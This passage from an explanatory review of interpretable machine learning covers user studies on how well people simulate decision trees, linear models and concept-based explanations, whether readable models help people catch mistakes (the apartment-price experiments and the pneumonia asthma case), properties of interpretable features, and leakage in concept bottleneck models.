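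None of these additions had a significant effect on accuracy, but the larger rule sets may still have been harder. Lage and colleagues dropped everyone who failed the practice questions, so the remaining participants could already do the task reasonably well. Participants were also told to put accuracy before speed, so they could spend longer on harder problems. In pilot studies with time pressure, accuracy was much lower.

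The question about a changed input was the hardest. People took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer on it than on forward simulation, depending on the experiment, and got it wrong more often. They couldn't use a shortcut like the one in the linear credit score because the change always moved the case to a different rule, so they probably had to simulate the model twice and compare the answers.

### Few features and many operations

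A model with very few features can still take a long time to work through. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, measured size by the number of operations a computer performs when it runs a model on one input. They gave each of 1,000 people online a decision tree, a small neural network and a logistic regression, which is a linear model that converts its total to a number between 0 and 1. The data were artificial, with two, three or five features labeled only with letters.

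For the tree, people followed a diagram. For the other two models they filled in a worksheet that took them through each multiplication and addition, and then answered yes or no depending on whether the result was above 0.5. Afterwards, the researchers changed one input and asked for the new answer. People could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks to fill in again. These are the results for the 930 people who passed an addition question and said they had tried their best:

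| Model | Right on the first input | Right on the changed input | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Slack and colleagues balanced the answers so that someone guessing would get each question right half the time and both questions in a pair right a quarter of the time. The 54% for the neural network is not significantly better than guessing. The figure for logistic regression is also low for a model that researchers routinely describe as interpretable. If everyone who failed to follow it guessed, only about 27% of people followed it on the first input, compared with 54% for the tree.

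No model in the experiment had more than five features, so a limit of seven, or even five, would not have excluded any of them. One network had only two inputs, but its worksheet required 18 multiplications. Slack and colleagues also show a decision tree that uses two features, *a* and *b*, and takes up to ten conditions to reach an answer. Three of their four datasets were rotated, which probably explains the tree's depth. If the boundary between yes and no runs diagonally across two features, a tree that tests one feature at a time has to approximate it with a staircase of conditions.

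The worksheets should have removed most of the burden on working memory, because each step involved only two numbers and a result, but many people still made mistakes. Slack and colleagues suspect that some of them never understood the arithmetic tasks. Someone who understood the logistic regression could have skipped its last and most daunting step, which involves raising 2.7 to a power. The result is above 0.5 whenever the total is above zero, so the sign of the total is enough to determine the prediction.

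These results look very different from those of Lage and colleagues, and much of the difference may come from who was included in the analysis. Lage and colleagues analysed 41% of the people they recruited, while Slack and colleagues analysed 93%. A high score among people who passed a practice test and a low score among nearly all recruits can both be accurate, because they measure how simulatable a model is for different audiences.

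People took longer on models with more operations. Some spent over half an hour on a neural network, and Slack and colleagues think these participants might have given up if they had not feared losing their pay. Accuracy fell clearly with the number of operations only for decision trees. There was no clear trend for the other two models, though the range of sizes was narrow. The researchers had planned to include data with ten features but dropped it when pilot participants took too long.

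They also suggest, tentatively, that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations. Only the largest neural networks were that big, so the experiment can't show whether the difficulty comes from the number of operations or the type of model. For a tree, the number of operations is also more than three times the number of conditions on the path, because the computer has to fetch each value and check whether it has reached a leaf. By their count, a path of five conditions takes 17 operations and a path of ten takes 32, so 100 operations would be a path of about 33 conditions.

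### Explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts

Researchers often explain an image classifier's predictions using concepts, which are features with everyday names such as "bed" or "sofa". In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how many concepts people can handle. They took a neural network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and fitted a linear model that predicts the network's output from the concepts in the photograph. In one example, a bed adds 4.2 to the score for "bedroom" and a coffee table subtracts 1.5. The list has 37 concepts and ends with a flower, which subtracts 0.1.

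The researchers divided 125 people, recruited online, into four groups. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and the fourth saw example photographs instead. Everyone worked through ten photographs. People with a concept-based explanation ticked each concept they could see, while the interface added up the scores for four possible scenes. They then chose the scene they thought the network had predicted.

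| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Share of the concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Accuracy in predicting the network's output | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

People spent more time on the longer explanations but less on each concept: about 2.2 seconds with 8 concepts, 1.7 with 16 and 1.4 with 32. They may have missed more because they hurried.

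Prediction accuracy hardly changed between the group with 8 concepts and the group with 32. All the groups did much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four scenes. The concept-based explanations were barely better than the example photographs, which took less time.

In the three concept groups, each person ticked concepts, and a computer used them to add up a score for each scene. Ramaswamy and colleagues counted the highest-scoring scene as that person's prediction. These groups' percentages therefore reflect how well people can supply a linear model with correct inputs, which is only part of simulating it. Someone who had to add up 32 weights by hand for each of four scenes might well have done worse than someone with 8.

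The researchers used only photographs for which correct ticks would produce the network's answer, so any wrong prediction came from ticking the wrong concepts. People given 8 concepts missed 28% of those present and got 35% of the predictions wrong, while people given 32 missed 43% and got 36% wrong. Mistakes seem to have mattered less with the longer explanations, perhaps because many of the added concepts had small weights. Missing a flower, for example, is probably less likely to change the prediction than missing a bed.

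The finding that accuracy stayed flat is also less certain than the three nearly identical numbers suggest. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 27 percentage points. If the groups were roughly equal in size, each had about thirty people, and the experiment could easily have missed a real drop of five or even ten points.

### How 32 became a limit

Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that explanations become much less useful in practice beyond an upper bound of 32 concepts. This conclusion rests on recognition and on what people said they preferred, not on prediction, which did not get worse.

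The share of concepts that people recognised fell by 10.7 points between 8 and 16 concepts, but by only 4.2 points between 16 and 32, so the recognition results give no reason to treat 32 as a threshold. Nobody in this part of the study saw more than 32 concepts, so it provides no evidence about larger numbers.

Ramaswamy and colleagues showed participants how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the network's predictions, and asked which they would choose. 33% chose 16 concepts, 28% chose 8, 21% chose 32, and only 6% chose 64. One person wrote "the lesser, the better", while another chose 16 because the larger explanations were not much more accurate. Reasons like the second depend on the trade-off participants were shown, so more people might have chosen 64 if accuracy had kept rising steeply up to that point. Most participants also knew little about machine learning,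 and the researchers acknowledge that a developer looking for faults in a model might accept a longer explanation.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues soon applied this limit in *UFO* (2023), a method for generating concept-based explanations that lets the user set the number of concepts. They cited their earlier study as showing that people can realistically reason with only a small number, typically 16 or 32, and used 16 in their main experiments. In those experiments, they made explanations more or less understandable by changing how they encoded each concept, for example as present or absent instead of as a probability. They kept the number of concepts fixed, so their results do not show whether 16 was a good choice.

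Capping the length of each explanation may also do little to limit how much a person has to read. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for minimal sets of concepts that preserve a classifier's prediction when all other concepts are erased. For a photograph of a ship, "harbour" alone may be enough, out of hundreds of concepts. But many different sets can be enough for the same photograph. With one search method, they found an average of 548 sets for each photograph of a car that one classifier had recognised correctly. For satellite images of lakes that another classifier had mistaken for pasture, the average was over 10,000. They therefore report the sets that recur most often across many images. A person who read only those would have a short account of the classifier's usual behaviour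 but could still be surprised by a particular case.

### Different measures of size

The two-feature tree from Slack and colleagues' paper shows how far apart these measures can be. Someone counting features would call it tiny, smaller than the smallest explanation in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study. Its longest path has ten conditions, which is three more than the deepest question Piltaver and colleagues asked. In computer operations, the same path has a length of 32. Each measure also leaves out something that affects how hard a model is to follow:

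| Measure | Who used it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Question depth | Piltaver and colleagues | The parts of the tree that a general question would involve |
| Lines and new concepts | Lage and colleagues | Whether people already know the concepts |
| Operations | Slack and colleagues | That multiplying two decimals is harder than comparing two numbers |
| Concepts | Ramaswamy and colleagues | How large each weight is, and how easy each concept is to spot |

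These experiments show no common threshold, partly because they weren't well suited to finding one. Lage and colleagues used a linear fit for response times, in which the tenth line adds as much time as the third, so it cannot reveal a point where people suddenly fail. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested only three sizes. Slack and colleagues' suggestion of 100 operations comes from one type of model.

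There is no sign that accuracy drops sharply at four or seven items. People classified animals just as accurately when the answer was seven conditions down a decision tree as when it was one, perhaps because they kept the tree in view and worked through the conditions one at a time. Larger models can still make people less accurate. Slack and colleagues found this with trees, and Lage and colleagues report that experiments with apartment prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others found longer models harder to simulate accurately.

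The time available is probably a better guide for choosing a model's size than a fixed number of features. At the median speeds in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, someone with half a minute per photograph could get through 16 concepts but not 32. With a full minute, they could get through 32 but would overlook more of what was in the picture.

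## Does being able to simulate a model help people use it and catch its mistakes?

People seldom need to predict a model's output themselves, because a computer can calculate it faster and without arithmetic errors. Those who argue for readable models expect simulatability to help people make better decisions and miss fewer mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested some of these expectations in four experiments with 3,800 people. The people who could simulate the model best did not use it any better, and seeing a model's weights sometimes made people less likely to correct a large mistake.

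### The claimed benefits

One claim is that a person can predict how a readable model will treat a new case. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, point out that people can reason counterfactually about linear models, for example by working out how a lower debt ratio would change the credit score in the first section.

Faults should also be easier to find in readable models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an overly complicated black box may be flawed without anyone knowing, because it is hard to troubleshoot. Adding a second model to explain it may not help, since someone then has to troubleshoot both.

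Rudin also expects people to find it easier to add facts that a model lacks when they can read the model. COMPAS, the tool from the first section that predicts reoffending, doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know they need to. They would see the omission if they could see the formula.

Being able to simulate a model also lets people contest its decisions. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach's *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* describes a teacher whose score from an evaluation system changed dramatically in a year. The system used only students' test scores, and an explanation that made this clear would have given the school a reason to trust it less. The paper also notes that US law requires lenders to explain credit decisions, which is why the industry mostly uses models simple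 enough to serve as their own explanation. The refused loan applicant in the first section could redo the lender's sum and notice that it includes a late payment that never happened.

The apartment experiments tested versions of all these claims except the one about contesting decisions.

### Identical predictions, four presentations

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the selling prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with a model's help. Everyone saw eight features of each apartment, including its size, its number of bedrooms and its distance from the subway. The model was linear and used either two of these features or all eight. Some people saw a clear model, with its weights visible, and others saw a black box that showed only its predictions. These two choices gave four groups. The two-feature model was

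$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000.$$

The eight-feature model kept these three numbers and added weights for the other six features.

The researchers rounded all predictions to the nearest $100,000 and, with one exception described below, chose apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions matched. All four groups saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented. If the models had predicted different prices, people might have done better with one of them simply because it was more accurate.

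The first experiment had 1,250 participants recruited online, including a fifth group with no model. People practised on ten apartments and learned what each had sold for. They then saw twelve new apartments, ten ordinary ones followed by two with odd layouts. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price.

### Better simulation without better estimates

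These are the averages for the ten ordinary apartments:

| | Clear, 2 features | Clear, 8 features | Black box, 2 features | Black box, 8 features | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 | – |
| Distance between own estimate and the model's | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 | – |
| Error in estimating the selling price | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 | $331,000 |

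People who saw the clear two-feature model simulated it best, by a wide margin. People who saw all eight weights did worst, with a larger average error than people who saw no weights and worked only from the practice examples. The eight-feature sum is long, and one of its weights may have looked like a mistake. The model subtracts money for each additional room, because the other features already account for bedrooms and bathrooms. The vaccination weight in Lipton's flu example can mislead people in the same way.

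Simulating the model well did not lead people to follow it more closely. Estimates were on average $155,000 away from the model's in the group with the clear two-feature model and $151,000 away in the group with the eight-feature black box, which is not a significant difference. People would have made better estimates by following the model, whose average error on these ten apartments was about $180,000. Having a model helped, as the comparison with the fifth group shows, but being able to read it did not help further.

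The clear eight-feature model also did worst on the other two measures in the table, although the gap in price estimates was only about 1% of the average selling price. The researchers singled out this group after seeing the results, so the comparison is weaker evidence than their planned tests.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. By the formula above, it is worth 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, and the bathrooms account for about 59% of the total before the subtraction. Both models therefore put it at $1.5 million. People who saw a clear model stayed closer to that price than people who saw a black box, although the researchers had expected those who could see the $350,000 weight per bathroom to realise that the price was too high.

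The researchers invented this apartment, so it has no true price, though few buyers would pay $700,000 for two extra bathrooms in a small one-bedroom. The other odd apartment was real. It had one bedroom and two bathrooms and sold for $649,000. The models predicted $1.2 million and $1.1 million, the exception to the rule that their predictions had to match. People who saw a clear model made larger errors when pricing this apartment than people who saw a black box, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

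These results cast some doubt on Rudin's argument about missing facts. People with the clear two-feature model were in much the same position as a judge who can read the COMPAS formula. They could see that the model ignored the number of bedrooms, and they knew that number, but they still corrected the model less than people who couldn't see what it used.

A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people in the first one. The main results were the same.

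### Overload, anchoring or persuasion

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they saw any model. They then saw the model's predictions and could revise their estimates. To measure how far they moved, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{model's prediction} - \text{first estimate}|}.$$

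Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and revises the estimate to $900,000 has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.64 for the clear two-feature model and 0.60 for the eight-feature black box, and this difference was also not significant.

When all the clear models are compared with all the black boxes, people gave the clear ones slightly more weight. In the first experiment, though, people stayed slightly further from the clear models' predictions than from the black boxes'. Because the effect changed direction between two large experiments, it is probably too unreliable to base a product on.

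This time, people who saw a clear model corrected its mistakes on the odd apartments as well as everyone else did. The researchers suggested two possible reasons. People may have already looked closely at each apartment before the model could distract them. The change may also have reduced anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their own estimate with their guess about the model's price still on the screen. Those who could simulate the model had guessed a high price for the three-bathroom apartment, while those with a black box had guessed lower because they wrongly assumed the model would account for the odd layout. If anchoring was the cause, simulating the model well contributed to people's failure to correct its mistakes in those experiments.

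A small pilot also suggests that people's own estimates move toward the predictions of a model they can simulate. Participants saw the model after each estimate, and those with the clear two-feature model began to make first estimates close to its predictions before seeing them. This is useful when the model is right, but when the model is wrong, people have a less independent opinion.

The fourth experiment had 800 participants and used only the two-feature model. The researchers removed the guessing step, so people no longer had their own guess to anchor on. They also showed half the participants a message that flagged odd apartments as possible outliers. These were the average estimates for the apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet:

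| | Clear model | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| Warning | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |

Anchoring on a guess cannot be the whole explanation, because there was a gap of $110,000 without the warning. The gap disappeared with the warning. There was also no significant difference between the clear model and the black box when the warning was given for an even more unusual apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

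Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that clear models probably cause information overload. They mean visual overload, in which a crowded screen keeps people from noticing an apartment's odd layout, and they distinguish this from the load on working memory. The experiments are therefore not evidence that the number of features exceeded the working-memory limits described by Miller or Cowan.

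The fourth experiment fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. The clear two-feature model added only three numbers to the screen, which is a small amount to cause overload. Eight weights should also have distracted people more than two, but in the earlier experiments the number of features had no strong effect on how well people corrected the mistakes. A visible sum may instead make a price look justified. Someone who sees $350,000 counted three times knows where the $1.5 million comes from, and may take that as a reason to believe it. A warning could work equally well against this kind of persuasion and against inattention. The researchers did not ask people to think aloud or explain their estimates, so the data cannot separate the two explanations.

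Either way, the remedies would be similar. The researchers suggest warning people about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and showing the weights only on request.

### Professionals, bonuses and flawed models

The participants in these experiments were laypeople doing one short task with a linear model, for a fee that did not depend on their accuracy. Experts, or people with more at stake, might make better use of a clear model. Later studies have had mixed results, partly because few isolate the effect of being able to read the model.

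In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 laypeople predicted hourly bicycle rentals from six features, such as temperature and time of day. They could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. The model was a generalised additive model, which adds up one contribution per feature like a linear model but lets each contribution follow a curve. About half the participants saw graphs of the curves.

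Of the participants who had to decide whether to use the model, 64% chose it if they had seen the graphs, compared with 60% if they had not. Across all participants, the average error was 109 bicycles with the graphs and 116 without. Neither difference was significant. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect such a small effect reliably, so a slight benefit is still possible. Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles had a much larger effect, raising the share who chose it from 51% to 74%.

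Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, used the same rental data but deliberately made the model worse by training it on too few cases, so that it learned, for example, that high winds increase demand. The 42 participants were professionals whose jobs involved making decisions. After seeing the curves and practising on 16 cases with feedback, they were more accurate than the model, with an average error of 99 bicycles compared with 121. When asked where the model was most wrong, they picked the right range of values about 33% of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing.

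This is the most encouraging result for readable models, but the study had no group that used the same model as a black box. Anyone who has cycled into a headwind could use that experience to correct some of the model's predictions without seeing a curve. The researchers had also told participants that the model was imperfect, which may have had the same effect as the warning in the fourth apartment experiment.

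*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that factory experts performed 7.7 percentage points better, and medical experts 4.7 points better, with explanations than with a black box alone. The explanations let them check the AI's reasoning against what they knew about the job. This gain did not come from simulatability, because the experts had explanations of individual predictions and not a model they could work through.

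### Reading a model to find its faults

Unlike their participants, the researchers in the apartment study used the clear model to predict a mistake. They saw from the $350,000 weight that the model would overvalue bathrooms, and they made up an apartment to trigger that error. They give this as one reason to keep building clear models even if the people who use the predictions gain little. Another reason they give is that officials may need to check that a model used in court doesn't rely on race.

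On this view, simulatability is mainly for developers and auditors. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) similarly distinguishes engineers, who need explanations of a model's errors, from end users, who need a high-level rationale that helps them decide whether to trust an output.

The best-known case of someone finding a fault by reading a model comes from a mid-1990s project, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. One system produced readable rules, one of which assigned a lower risk of death to patients with a history of asthma.

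The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, and the team assumed these networks had learned the same pattern. It knew several ways to remove the asthma effect from a network, but it rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. If pregnant women also received especially aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have recommended sending them home too. The team chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma was protective, but the team could correct this by changing just one weight.

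Caruana and colleagues later trained a generalised additive model on data from 14,199 of the project's patients. It again scored asthma as protective, and it did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. The rules from the 1990s did not include chest pain. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of this work, adds that the old neural network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too, without anyone noticing. A readable model can therefore expose a fault in a more complicated model only if both have learned it.

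The asthma case is better evidence for what Lipton calls decomposability than for simulatability, which had little to do with the discovery of the fault. The later model has 56 components, one for each of 46 features and ten for pairs of features, and few doctors would want to work through all of them for a patient. To find the fault, a reader needed only one clearly labeled component and enough medical knowledge to see that it was dangerous.

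Someone who finds a strange pattern still has to decide what to do about it. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, show how an editor for such models can delete the asthma effect and smooth out a sudden rise in risk around age 86. They call the deletion conservative, because one could argue that asthma should raise the risk. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana points out that the unedited model is correct for insurance. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they normally get, while a doctor deciding on that care needs a different answer.

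Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, doubts that people need to read models. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and Shen argues that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trust. Even the asthma case gives this argument some support, because a tester could have run the neural network twice on the same patient, with and without asthma, and seen the predicted risk fall. A computer could repeat this for all 46 features in moments.

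Testing is harder when a fault comes from a combination of features, since 46 features form 1,035 pairs and many more groups of three. A tester also has to decide which results look wrong, as does someone reading the model. Shen accepts that reading a model can help when people cannot specify beforehand what they want from it, and the pneumonia team was roughly in that position.

The asthma story is a single case that people retell because someone reading the model found the fault, so it doesn't show how often developers miss faults in readable models. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe a study in which they and their collaborators watched data scientists use two interpretability tools, one of them for generalised additive models, to look for common problems in a model. The data scientists often trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the graphs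 showed.

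## What makes a single feature readable?

The credit score in the first section has only three features. A data scientist might store the same model like this:

$$\text{score} = 560 + 20x_1 - 20x_2 - 60x_3$$

The refused applicant now has the values −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and scores 560 − 10 − 10 − 30 = 510. Each applicant gets the same score from both formulas, and the arithmetic is equally short. But the refused applicant can no longer tell from the formula that late payments contributed to the refusal.

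*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) claims that models are only as interpretable as their features. It draws on five projects, including one with social workers who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. The social workers saw a risk score from a linear model with more than 400 features. People had chosen these features by hand and described them in ordinary English (one read "role of child is sibling is FALSE"), but the features still caused most of the confusion and distrust.

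### Ten properties

Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mention interpretable features. Only 30 gave even a brief definition, and only one measured how interpretable its features were by testing users. They propose ten more specific properties, many of which they illustrate with a model that predicts a car's top speed:

| Property | What it requires | A feature that has it | A feature that lacks it |
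|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | It correlates with what the model predicts | Horsepower | Colour |
| Model-compatible | The model can accept it without an error | Horsepower | Colour, stored as a word |
| Model-ready | It has the exact form used in training | Normalised horsepower | Horsepower |
| Readable | Users know the words or codes | Age | x12 |
| Human-worded | Users would put it that way themselves | "The child has no siblings" | "The child has siblings: FALSE" |
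| Understandable | It is a real-world quantity users can reason about | Age | log(humidity) |
| Meaningful | Users have reason to think it bears on the prediction | Horsepower | Parents' date of birth is missing |
| Abstract concept | It combines measurements into an idea users already have | A student's participation in a course | Hours of video watched |
| Trackable | Users can find the raw data behind it | Average heart rate, shown with the original signal | A filled-in value that nobody has marked as such |
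| Simulatable | Users can recalculate it from the raw data | Total miles travelled per year | Test grade over time |

A feature can have some of these properties without the others. The engineered feature x12 may predict top speed well and be ready for the model, but it is useless to a driver. Principal components, which are weighted sums of all the original features, are also usually unreadable. "Test grade over time" is readable, but it could mean the slope of a trend line or the gap between the latest grade and the average.

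The missing date of birth is easy to understand, but one reviewer of the child welfare model could not imagine why it would lower a child's risk.

The list comes from experience on projects and not from experiments, so it doesn't show how much each property helps.

### One income in four forms

A linear model can use words only after they are converted into numbers, and many training procedures work better when all the features have similar ranges. Converting and rescaling can each make a feature harder to read.

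Suppose an applicant earns $60,000. Applicants earn $50,000 on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely incomes spread around the average) of $25,000.

| Form | Value | What a person can still read | How to translate it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised | 0.4 | The income is somewhat above average | Multiply by 25,000 and add 50,000 |
| Logarithm (base 10) | 4.78 | The order of incomes and, with practice, their rough size | Raise 10 to this power |
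| Binned | $50,000–$100,000 | The range | Impossible, because the exact income is gone |
| One-hot coded | 0, 0, 1, 0 | The range, if the columns have names | Find the column with the 1, which gives the range |

Standardising a feature means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is $25,000, a weight of 20 means 20 points for every extra $25,000, or 0.8 points per thousand dollars. The rewritten credit score also uses standardised features. Assuming that account age has an average of 10 years and a standard deviation of 4 years, the original 5 points per year became 5 × 4 = 20 points per standard deviation. A data scientist may prefer these weights because they make features with different units easier to compare.

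A logarithm turns equal ratios into equal steps. If the weight is 40, doubling an income adds about 12 points, whether it goes from $30,000 to $60,000 or from $60,000 to $120,000. The logarithm of an income can be converted back to dollars exactly, but the weight has no single equivalent in points per dollar. An extra $1,000 adds about 0.57 points at an income of $30,000 and about 0.14 at $120,000. A screen showing income in dollars next to the weight of 40 would therefore mislead people.

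Binning can treat incomes of $51,000 and $99,000 as identical and put $49,000 in a different group. It can still help readers if the boundaries mean something to them. The social workers relied on age groups such as infant, toddler and teenager. In a dataset about forests, Zytek and colleagues contrast the elevation label "subalpine" with an equal-width bin from 2,525 to 3,192 metres.

One-hot coding gives each bin its own yes-or-no column, so a feature with four bins becomes four columns. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* mentions that the credit-scoring company FICO used columns like these for account age, debt ratio and late payments. Counting the columns therefore overestimates how many features a person has to understand.

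Each weight also has to be read relative to a baseline. Data scientists usually leave out one of the four columns as the baseline, because the columns always add up to 1 and many different sets of weights would otherwise fit the data equally well. If the lowest bin is the baseline and the others have weights of 20, 35 and 45, our applicant gets 35 points more than someone in the lowest bin. If the second bin is the baseline instead, the weight for the applicant's bin is 15, although no score has changed.

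Zytek and colleagues warn that translating features back for readers is risky, because any explanation in a different form from the model's own may be less faithful to the model. For example, a developer could hide how race affects a model's predictions of reoffending by including it in a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors".

### Readable to whom?

Developers usually need to see features as the model uses them. If a bug standardises a feature with the wrong average, they could find it by looking at the standardised value, 0.4, but might miss it in a display that shows only $60,000. People who use or are affected by the predictions usually need features that describe the world.

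Those people want different amounts of detail. Zytek and colleagues worked with six clinicians, averaging 17.5 years of experience, on predicting complications after heart surgery. The clinicians often found a patient's original pulse signal more useful than its average. Security analysts preferred raw network logs to summaries such as the number of failed requests, because they had to investigate particular web domains. The social workers had too much to read, so Zytek and colleagues suggest combining referrals for physical, sexual and emotional abuse into one total.

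### Clear names and misleading weights

Some invented numbers show how the weight on vaccination in Lipton's flu example can change sign. Suppose vaccination lowers the risk of flu by 4 percentage points at any age, and being old raises it by 20. Suppose also that 80% of vaccinated people are old, compared with 20% of unvaccinated people. A linear model with both features gives vaccination a weight of −4. If the data scientist leaves out age, the weight becomes

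$$-4 + 20 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = +8.$$

Both weights are correct, but the −4 comes from comparing people of the same age, while the +8 comes from comparing vaccinated people with unvaccinated people, who are mostly younger. A reader who sees only "vaccination: +8" may conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

Including every relevant feature can also make individual weights hard to read. Suppose a credit model counts both late payments and missed payments, and the two counts are always equal. Weights of −30 and 0 give the same scores as −15 and −15, or as +20 and −50. In the last version, late payments seem to improve a person's credit. Real features rarely match exactly, but when they nearly do, a small change in the training data can shift the weights a lot. Only the total of −30 is stable, so replacing the two counts with their sum would give a readable weight.

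Something similar may explain the strange weight on the missing date of birth feature in the child welfare model. The model has more than 400 features, many of which probably overlap, so this weight may be offsetting the weights on others.

### Forcing a network to use named concepts

Photographs have no readable features to start with. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, dealt with this by splitting a neural network into two parts. The first part, $g$, turns an image into scores for a fixed list of named concepts. The second part, $f$, receives only those scores and makes the prediction:

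$$\text{prediction} = f(g(\text{image}))$$

For knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues used 10 concepts that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs, to predict the severity of arthritis. For photographs of birds, they used 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a linear second part that chose among 200 species. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can correct that score and get a new prediction. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy improved substantially.

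The part of the network that scores the concepts and the part that makes the final prediction can be trained separately or jointly. In joint training, mistakes in the final prediction also change how the network scores the concepts. The jointly trained model got 19.9% of the birds wrong, compared with 24.0% for separate training and 17.5% for an ordinary network. Joint training probably helped because it could adjust the concepts to suit the task, but an adjusted concept may no longer match its name.

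### Scores that carry more than their names

Researchers call it leakage when a concept's score carries information about the answer that the concept itself does not contain. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage can happen even with separate training. They trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using data without any 4s or 5s, so the correct answer to both was always no. A second network then used the two scores to tell odd digits from even ones. It was right 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without leakage.

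The scores contained this information because they depended on how close an image came to counting as a 4 or a 5. One digit might score 0.03 on "is a 4" and another 0.001, and the second network could use that difference. A person who reads both scores as "no" cannot reproduce the network's calculation, however well they know what a 4 looks like.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing a concept's score, $\hat{c}$, with its true label, $c$:

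$$\text{leakage} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}, y) - I(c, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Here $I$ is how much information one quantity gives about another, $y$ is the correct answer, and $H(y)$ is how uncertain the answer is to begin with. In the digit experiment, the true labels carry no information about whether a digit is odd or even, so all the information in the scores counts as leakage.

Parisini and colleagues describe how this could harm a patient. A model might recommend cancer treatments from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. If the right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, training may encode information about spread in the score for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change that hidden information, and the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to grade.

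In their experiments, leakage was higher when the list of concepts was incomplete and when the scores could carry more information than the labels. It also rose in seven of nine comparisons when the second part was linear but the true relationship was not. Making the second part simple enough to read can therefore make the concepts less readable.

### Rounding, blurring and other tests

One remedy is to round every score to yes or no. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) found almost no leakage in models that do this, but some became nearly useless. On a dataset with 40 concepts and 158 classes, models with rounded concepts were right 9–10% of the time, compared with 71–75% for models with continuous scores. A classifier given the true concept labels reached only about 12%, so most of the continuous models' accuracy must have come from information that the named concepts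 don't contain, even though these models predicted the concepts with at least 98% accuracy.

On the bird photographs, rounding reduced accuracy little or not at all, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Koh and colleagues had given every photograph of a species the same concept labels, even for parts that a particular photograph didn't show. A network can therefore score well by recognising the species and producing that species' list of concepts.

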